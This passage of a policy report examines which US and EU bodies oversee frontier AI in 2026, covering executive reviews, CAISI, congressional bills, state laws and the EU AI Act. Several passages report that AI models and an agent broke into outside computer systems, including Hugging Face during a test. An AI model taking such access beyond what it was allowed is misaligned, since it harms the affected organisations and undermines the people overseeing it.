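Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller AI companies also complained. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics said officials might be quietly deciding who got a head start, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

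The arrangement is only loosely voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it licensing in all but name, and its best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July, and the model came out the next day. Kessler added to the critics' case when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the process in the June order. The threat may be weaker than it sounds, because a company that refused could challenge the government's reading of export law in court. But it would lose sales while it waited for a ruling, and a few weeks' delay can be expensive for a new model.

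### CAISI's bad year

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Lutnick renamed it in 2025. It cannot compel developers to do anything, but Transformer reported that many people in Washington rate its technical staff among the best in government, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it for years.

It also has a small budget. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A separate $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. BIS has $122 million for enforcement alone and has asked for $301 million.

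CAISI's leadership kept changing. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run the centre since.

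CAISI's public work also shrank. In May the White House told it to take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its model assessments while officials carried out the new order. Some in the administration resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI was not among the named participants.

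The centre remained in place. By October the Commerce Department was managing the pre-release reviews and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The June order had given the NSA's director a central role in the process, but the day-to-day work seems to have stayed closer to the old arrangement than the order suggested.

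The White House then planned to have three senior officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a Reuters report published by CNA in October. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. That complaint is reasonable given the confusion in June. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

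Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might change or withhold unwelcome findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wanted nonpartisan experts to do this work. Others thought the centre could gain influence and money by being near the president.

The critics would worry less if CAISSI still published its reports. The centre was never legally independent, because it belongs to a department whose secretary serves the president. But outsiders could at least read its reports and compare them with what companies and other testers found. Officials described the June halt as a temporary measure while they carried out the order. The last of the order's deadlines passed in August, but the centre was still not publishing in November.

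### The Super Intelligence Force

By September public alarm had grown, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. On 29 September Trump hosted the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), who signed a one-page accord promising four layers of controls and audits, including internal tests, outside auditors and reviews by company boards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

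Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

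The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. If the count starts from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. According to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, the group adopted a charter at its first meeting in mid-October and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. This list is broader than the cyber trigger in the June order.

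Clayton has to reconcile people who disagree about oversight. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Sacks and Michael worried that new rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Both sides are well placed in the process. Bessent and Wiles are members of the task force, and Michael is a vice chair. Sacks is an outside participant and co-chairs the council studying the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

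So far the group has leaned towards letting companies police themselves, with some checking. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify the results and take action. The companies discussed next steps with the government in early December. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report, they undertook to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee that will judge compliance with the accord to meet by 31 January 2027. The task force's report is due the next day, so the committee's judgements would come too late to inform it.

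Kupor told Curi that several federal agencies might divide AI regulation among themselves, though he said it was too early to know. He gave some idea of how they might do so in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force*, where he spoke of enforcing existing law through the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. The Justice Department has already formed its own AI task force to coordinate its cases and deal with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

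Legal experts have warned that applying product-liability and anti-hacking laws to AI developers will be difficult, because those laws were not written for AI models. The three enforcement agencies would also need someone else to test the models, presumably CAISI or the NSA. The charter allows a simpler arrangement, in which the government transfers the task force's functions to an agency after the 120 days.

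## Which bodies do US bills and state laws put in charge?

Congress could settle who is in charge by naming a lead body in a statute. Its members have proposed bills that would choose the Energy Department, the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the NSA or a new agency, but none has become law. California, New York and Illinois already have their own frontier AI laws, and Congress is divided over whether a federal law should replace them.

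Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. President Trump could still veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That favours proposals with sponsors from both parties, which all those in the table have.

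| Proposal | Lead body | Trigger | Main powers | Who appoints its head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (September 2025) | Energy Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Tests models; developers that refuse to take part may not release them | President, with Senate approval |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | CAISI | Frontier models, as the draft defines them | Writes rules and licenses outside verifiers | Commerce Secretary |
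| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Writes rules and licenses outside verifiers; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Commerce Secretary (the November revision adds Senate approval) |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Department of Homeland Security | Training cost above $100 million, plus a revenue test | Orders a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | President, with Senate approval |
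| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Commerce writes the rules, NSA reviews the models | "Covered" foundation models | Reviews models before release | President, with Senate approval, for both |

### Energy, the NSA or Homeland Security

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge under S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and every developer of a model above the threshold would have to join. Developers would hand over the model's code, weights and training data on request. Anyone who released a model without taking part, including by publishing its weights, would pay at least $1 million a day.

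The bill would require a developer to take the test but not to pass it. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. If the developer had cooperated, the bill would not let the department stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have meant the programme partly as a way for Congress to learn. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and possibly on a new agency. The department would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so Energy might be in charge only until Congress knew enough to choose again. The senators don't explain in the bill why they chose Energy. A possible reason is that much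 of the testing would be classified, and the department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

The American AI Security Act would give the government more power. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA their models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

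This would in effect make the June order's voluntary review compulsory and widen it beyond hacking. Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the department within 15 days and keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

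This bill sets its thresholds in dollars instead of operations. Training must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The earlier example run, at roughly $150 million, would meet the first threshold. But a young company's first model would not meet the second, because it would have earned nothing the year before.

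The bill may also fail to cover the kind of accident that led to it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

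Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act that would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). (Three House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, outlined a different bill with the same name in November.) Warner has also called for an AI Safety Board, which Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes.

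The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a new agency. Developers would therefore want the agency to open as soon as possible, whereas under the other bills they benefit from delays in setting up the regulator.

### From CAISI to an Under Secretary

The proposal closest to a full system of oversight comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They have changed their minds at least once about which body should lead.

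Their first version was a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, published on 4 June. It gave CAISI the central role, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists CAISI in the first part of the bill, next to the definitions. The draft would have established CAISI in law, with a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present appropriation, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

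Obernolte also took a smaller step with a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The committee's page on *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* covers identifying risks and coordinating between government and industry, but mentions no new duties for developers. Such a law would make CAISI harder for a president to abolish, but CAISI would still depend on companies agreeing to share their models.

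The sponsors dropped CAISI from their main safety bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. The bill gives nearly all the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that doesn't yet exist.

Developers' duties under the act depend on their size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases it, and must tell the Under Secretary about serious safety incidents.
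- A "large" developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The act counts a developer as large if, over the past three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must in addition hire an independent verification organisation. This is an outside body, licensed by the Under Secretary, that continually checks whether the developer is controlling its risks well enough.

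The company behind the example run would be in the lowest group if that $150 million was most of what it had spent. A start-up that had spent billions but sold almost nothing would also be in the lowest group, however powerful its model, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to leave that group.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with certain weapons, commit serious crimes largely on its own, or escape its developer's or user's control.

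If a verifier concludes that such a risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and wilful violation is a crime.

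Anthropic asked for roughly this kind of statute in June. The act would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which he based on the risk from foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could use export law on the same ground.

One official would be at the centre, but others would share authority. Congress would set the threshold, which the Under Secretary could later raise but not lower. The Under Secretary would also write the detailed rules and collect the reports, while private verifiers would judge the risks at the biggest companies. Only the Secretary could stop a model. The US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who chose to take part would sue for the ordinary fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

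### An office created in one line

One objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it barely creates the office it depends on. The post appears only in the bill's definitions, which describe an Under Secretary "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The president normally chooses Commerce's under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, but under this bill the Secretary alone would choose the country's main AI regulator.

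None of the act's nine sections sets up an office, authorises money for one or lets one hire experts on special terms. The act gives only a narrow power to charge fees. The June draft went further on all of these points, although Congress would still have had to pass a separate law to provide the $100 million a year that the draft authorised.

The deadlines make the problem worse. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules: the minimum content of developers' safety plans, the licensing of verifiers, and the tests for when a model or plan has changed enough to need another review. BIS, an established bureau with its own lawyers, needed longer than that just to propose its much simpler reporting rule. An office that first had to find a leader, staff and office space would almost certainly miss the deadline. The licensing rules matter most, because no verifier can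 start work until they exist.

Trahan published a summary of a revised act on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month. The revised act replaces the Under Secretary with an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. That deals with the complaint about appointment, since senators could question the nominee in public and reject someone unqualified or too close to the industry. But an assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, and confirmation can take months, which would leave even less time for the rules. Confirmation by itself also doesn't bring staff or money.

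Trahan may also be losing Obernolte as her partner on the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that he had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. With a Democratic House, Trahan no longer needs Obernolte to pass the bill there, but it would probably not survive a veto without Republican support.

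### How committees shape the choice

House leaders send each bill to the committees responsible for its subject, and a bill that touches many subjects can get stuck in several of them. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft could have gone to as many as eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. By mid-September, eleven of the resulting bills had cleared the Science Committee and none had reached the House floor, a process Obernolte called "frustratingly slow".

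The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Trahan sits, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows a second referral to the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package.

Committees care which agency a bill names because they keep power over the agencies they oversee. They call officials to hearings, ask for documents and write the next law. A committee leader therefore has a reason to prefer a regulator the committee oversees and to resist one overseen by another committee. The kill switch bill names Homeland Security and is before the Homeland Security Committee. Gottheimer's bill names the NSA, so the Intelligence Committee also has a say.

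S. 2938 would give power to the Energy Department, but the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which doesn't oversee that department. Committee members would be voting to create an important AI programme that another committee would supervise.

Committee jurisdiction may also help explain why CAISI no longer appears in the FRONTIER Act. CAISI is part of NIST, which the Science Committee oversees, while a new Commerce official who polices companies fits more easily under the Energy and Commerce Committee. CAISI's troubles that summer are at least as good an explanation, since the sponsors may not have wanted a whole law to depend on such an unsettled office.

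A new committee devoted to AI is one way around the rivalry. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, would not rule out a select panel when asked in October. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. As of 4 December, senators had not decided whether to create their own committee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

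A select committee would have less reason to favour an existing agency and might find it easier to propose a new one. However, many select committees can investigate but can't send bills to the floor. If this one couldn't, the standing committees would still write the law and choose the regulator.

### What the states have done

**California** acted first, with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Like the federal bills, it applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

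Developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send the office summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the law's definitions.

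**New York's** RAISE Act puts different offices in charge. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Developers will report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. That office will also publish yearly reports. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

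The third law is **Illinois's** SB 315, which Trahan's office groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related frontier safety law.

California and New York both relied on existing agencies, one experienced in handling emergencies and the other in supervising powerful companies. In both states, the agency receives the reports but only the Attorney General can go to court, so enforcement depends on the agency noticing a problem and the Attorney General having the time and expertise to pursue it. Neither law sets up a body to test models or approve their release.

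Other states have tried to follow. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold that would have sent incident reports to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Utah Senate. The White House's disapproval evidently did Fiefia little harm with Republican voters, since he later beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in the June primary.

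### The campaign against state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Lawyers call both *preemption*. The Senate rejected broad preemption for AI on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and told other agencies to consider doing the same with their own grants. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports objections from governors of both parties. Ron DeSantis,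 Florida's Republican governor, argued that "an executive order can't block states".

He is right that an order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only a court can strike one down, and it must base its decision on a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is trying to supply part of the legal argument for such a decision. In July it asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

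The theory hasn't had a real test in court. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, but in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled. Together with the Utah letter, this suggests that pressure can change state laws even if the legal case behind it is doubtful. A state that would probably win in court may still back down to avoid the lawsuit or the loss of broadband money.

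### Replace the state laws or build on them?

Congress has two main options. It could replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal one, which lawyers call a *ceiling*, or it could set a *floor*, a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. If a federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, a ceiling would override both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's ordinary 15-day deadline, while a floor would override only California's.

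Obernolte and Trahan began near the first option. Their June draft would have imposed a three-year ban, which Congress could extend, on state laws about how developers build models. The narrower July version bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas (risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting). It protects general laws, rules for people who use AI, and laws about children. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a state could argue that its existing obligations are not "new". Trahan's November revision turns the clause into a federal minimum that states could exceed.

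The technology industry wants one standard. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that states could define the same products differently and that small firms would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

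These arguments apply better to AI law in general than to frontier models. The 131 laws cover all kinds of AI, but Trahan's office names only three on frontier safety, and at least the California and New York laws share a threshold and much of their structure. Small firms rarely train models of that size, and the companies that do can afford to send the same incident report to several offices. The industry's case would be stronger if twenty states passed such laws with different tests and deadlines. That could happen, since Democrats took full control of six more states in November.

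Opponents of a ceiling worry mostly about speed. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers who warned in June that companies would use the three-year ban to challenge state laws in court. Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which the FRONTIER Act addresses, to the federal government. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, and that the ordinary rules on conflicting laws could then settle any remaining conflicts.

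A ceiling would also remove some protections without replacing them. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers at AI companies. The June draft did too, but the July bill does not. Both *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, and the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* criticize this omission. The essay points out that an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the Under Secretary through the bill's own confidential channel. It also calls displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review.

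That bet looks worse given how little the July bill does to set up its own office. If Congress suspended the state laws on the day the act passed and the Under Secretary took two years to start work, California's emergency office would stop receiving reports long before the federal office was ready to read them. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules are finished.

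With a federal floor, courts would probably have to decide, one dispute at a time, whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. That is hard when the state law is stricter on deadlines but looser on audits. It would also be harder to get White House support for a floor, because the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a ceiling and is drafting a testing and auditing bill with a floor.

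Whether federal law sets a ceiling or a floor affects how many bodies a developer reports to. With a ceiling, incident reports would go to one federal office. With a floor, the developer might also have to report to California's emergency services office and New York's financial regulator. SB 53 could reduce some of this duplication by letting California's office accept reports made under federal rules at least as strict as its own.

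## Who sets and enforces the threshold in the European Union?

In the European Union, developers of frontier models answer mainly to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's legislators wrote the 10²⁵ threshold into the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The Commission decides which models count as dangerous enough for the extra duties, and only it can fine developers that neglect them. National authorities supervise most other AI, and many governments were slow to appoint them.

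### How a model comes under the rules

The Act's term for a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning one advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under *Article 51*, which the European Commission publishes online, a model has this status if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to a model that has them.

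Compute is a shortcut to the first route. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Strictly speaking, then, the European test is about what a model can do, and compute stands in for ability until someone shows otherwise. (The Commission can change the figure itself, unless Parliament or the member states object.)

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The earlier example run passes 10²⁵ before the end of its third day. If its developer learns three weeks before the start that this will happen, the notice is due no later than a week before training begins. If the developer learns only one week before the start, the deadline is a week into the run, when the model is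 already well past the threshold.

Along with the notice, the developer may contest the result by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company would have the most natural case if its training run went badly and produced a model no better than much smaller ones. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support.

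The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute than the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. This power matters because developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute, for instance by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

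A developer whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, though it may protect trade secrets.

### Who does what

The AI Office does the daily work. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, points out that the Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission. The office is therefore part of the Commission's staff and has no separate legal existence.

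Several groups advise the Commission. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, chosen by the Commission, who can warn about particular models and help evaluate them. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, coordinates national authorities and gives advice, so a government can use it to complain about how the Commission treats a developer but cannot overrule the decision. A separate forum represents companies, universities and campaign groups.

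Each member state needs two kinds of authority for AI *systems*, the finished products that people use. A *market surveillance authority* checks products already on sale and can impose fines. A *notifying authority* approves the outside bodies that assess some high-risk products before sale. One country may have many market surveillance authorities, since a bank regulator and a medicines agency can each supervise AI in their own field.

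This split makes practical sense. Member states already had inspectors for medical devices, lifts and toys, and a national regulator is better placed to look into a hiring tool used by local employers. But a frontier model is the same product in all 27 countries, and very few companies make one. Engineers who can examine it are scarce, and 27 separate teams would mostly duplicate one another's work.

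The EU had also seen problems with national enforcement. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts the AI Act's central fines with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, where fragmentation among national authorities slowed enforcement. Critics have accused some of those authorities of being inconsistent and under-resourced.

### The compromise of 2023

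The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, contained neither the threshold nor a central supervisor for models. It sorted AI by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing, and left enforcement largely to national authorities. A model with many uses fitted badly into that scheme, and legislators could hardly ignore the problem after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

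The law needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a "foundation model", regardless of how much compute the developer had used. Parliament also wanted an AI Office set up as an independent EU body with its own legal personality.

That autumn, negotiators discussed a tiered approach, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy objected in November. In a joint paper, they argued that the law should regulate how people use AI and leave the models themselves to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish *model cards*, short descriptions of what a model can and cannot do, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral AI,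 as Germany did in Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules for models.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but left much of the detail to codes of practice, which companies would help write. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Algolia's *AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, already includes the two-week deadline and the Commission's power to designate models.

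The deal gave Parliament binding duties backed by fines, and it gave the three governments light treatment for most models and a threshold that applied to almost no one at the time. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about twice the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and no European model was known to exceed it. That probably made the deal easier for the French and German governments to accept. The Commission became the supervisor, with the work done in-house and without the independence Parliament had wanted.

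### Many governments missed their deadline

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities. According to a table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, only nine states had designated both kinds by 17 June 2026. Another twelve had only a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had formally appointed neither.

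Member states' choices varied. Italy chose its National Cybersecurity Agency to supervise the market and a digital agency as its notifying authority, under a law in force since October 2025. Denmark's law took effect on the deadline and put the Agency for Digital Government in charge of coordination. Ireland gave the work to 15 existing bodies, while Cyprus gave all of it to its Commissioner of Communications.

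Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, and gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, telecoms and railways. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the financial regulator BaFin and the state media authorities remain responsible for their own fields, so that companies can deal with officials they already know. The Institut für Europäische Politik's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026) explains that the government wanted an existing body with technical experience to avoid duplication and be ready quickly.

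The best-documented cause of Germany's delay is the collapse of its coalition government in November 2024, not a fight between ministries. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) warned within days that the collapse could delay the law. After an election, a new digital ministry took over the work and published its draft, BMDS (2025), in September 2025, after the deadline. The cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, and parliament needed several more months.

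Ministries still had to settle how the economics and justice ministries might split some of the costs, since an early draft left the ratio blank. But this is an ordinary budget question, and there is no public evidence that it delayed the law for long.

The louder dispute was with the data protection authorities, which wanted a larger role. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, noted in HmbBfDI's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025) that the AI Act already puts such authorities in charge of supervising high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice. It was still undecided who would supervise AI in other areas, such as schools. That September, Berlin's data protection commissioner, the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2025), objected that the draft also let the Bundesnetzagentur supervise AI used by state governments. The commissioner called this unconstitutional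 for tasks that belong to the states.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *Germany's Implementation Act for the EU AI Act*, the ministry said informally that it wanted to concentrate the powers to keep bureaucracy low and the system friendly to innovation. The final law lets the states hand supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur if they choose, which seems to address at least part of the constitutional complaint. The dispute may have caused some of the delay, but the change of government better explains most of it.

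None of this stopped the Commission from supervising frontier models, because its power over them doesn't depend on national authorities. A company selling a high-risk AI product in a country without an authority was in a less certain position. Fuchs complained that German companies had no official contact to answer their questions.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

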